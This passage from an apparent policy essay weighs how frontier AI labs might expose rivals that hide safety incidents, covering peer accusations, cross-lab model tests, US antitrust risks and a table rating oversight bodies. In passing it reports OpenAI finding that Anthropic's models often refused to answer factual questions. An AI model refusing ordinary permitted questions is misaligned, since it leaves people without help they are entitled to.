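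At the end of each quarter, the Forum could have every member send the Forum's staff a sealed list of the labs it suspects, and the staff would open all the lists at once. Getting honest lists would be harder, because the model requires that a lab's announcement never affect its own payoff. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so accusing it could lower the value of their stakes. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and could profit from accusing it falsely. A majority of Anthropic's five peers would have to include at least one investor, so OpenAI and Meta could not convict it on their own, but it would also be harder to convict when it has concealed something.

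In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on some of each other's publicly available models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions. This is some evidence that competitors can criticise each other in public without ending their cooperation.

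Because such a test examines a model and not the lab's records, it could reveal a fault that the developer had hidden, but not whether the developer already knew about it. The test also can't cover a model that a lab uses only internally, unless the lab gives a rival access. Several of the incidents OpenAI published in 2026 involved models it had not released.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and sharing technical warnings seldom does that. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The federal law on cyber threat sharing also exempts exchanges of threat indicators from the antitrust rules, but an opinion that a rival is hiding something is not a threat indicator.

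It is riskier because the rival can lose customers as a result. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned an engineering society's letter that cast doubt on the safety of a newcomer's boiler device. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who sat on the responsible committee, had helped draft the inquiry that produced the letter. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter against the newcomer. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A false verdict on a lab's honesty could do similar damage, and labs could face the same accusation if their own staff had helped reach it.

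Punishing a lab for concealing incidents creates a second legal risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided that a buying cooperative did not automatically violate antitrust law by expelling a member, but it left room for stricter treatment if the group has market power or controls something competitors need. Excluding a lab from an exchange of incident reports deters concealment only if the reports are valuable, but the more the lab needs them to compete, the stronger its legal case against the others.

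Labs could be sued for coordinating with one another. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not incident reports, and it may fail. But lawyers defending the companies' public statements are unlikely to welcome a private meeting where competitors vote on one another's honesty.

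Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Guidance would be quicker to obtain, and the Justice Department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but guidance doesn't stop customers from suing. A waiver would protect the labs only if it also covered private claims, and one written for talks about the pace of development might not cover accusations of concealment.

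Labs could reduce the risk by sending their evidence to an independent rater and letting it decide both the verdict and the penalty, so that they would not have to agree among themselves on how to treat a rival. The planned authority could be that rater, but three competitors are founding it and discussing who should lead it. If it gave Cohere a bad rating, Gomez's complaint about a cartel could turn into a lawsuit. Keeping the founders' employees out of individual verdicts would help the authority in court and make its verdicts more accurate.

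### The bodies against the model's conditions

In the table, "unknown" means the organisers have not decided or have not published an answer. The penalty column shows whether a bad verdict reliably harms the lab.

| Body | Sees internal records | Judges whether incident reports are complete | Verdict reaches all labs | Independent of the labs it judges | Penalty | Covers the main American labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
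| **Planned standards authority** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; three labs are founding it | Unknown | Fails at first; Meta is likely to be outside |
| **Auditors under the White House accord** | Unknown | Unknown | Fails; reports go to the lab's own board | Doubtful; each lab hires its own | Unknown; left to the board | Meets |
| **AI Safety Index** | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets | Fails; mainly embarrassment | Meets |
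| **METR's investigations** | Meets, if the lab consents | Fails | Meets, when published | Partly; depends on labs for access | Fails | Fails; one lab at a time |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Fails | Fails | Fails; issues no verdicts | Fails; the labs are its members | Fails | Partly; xAI is outside |
| **Labs testing each other's models** | Fails | Fails | Meets, when published | Fails; the testers are competitors | Fails | Fails; two labs in 2025 |
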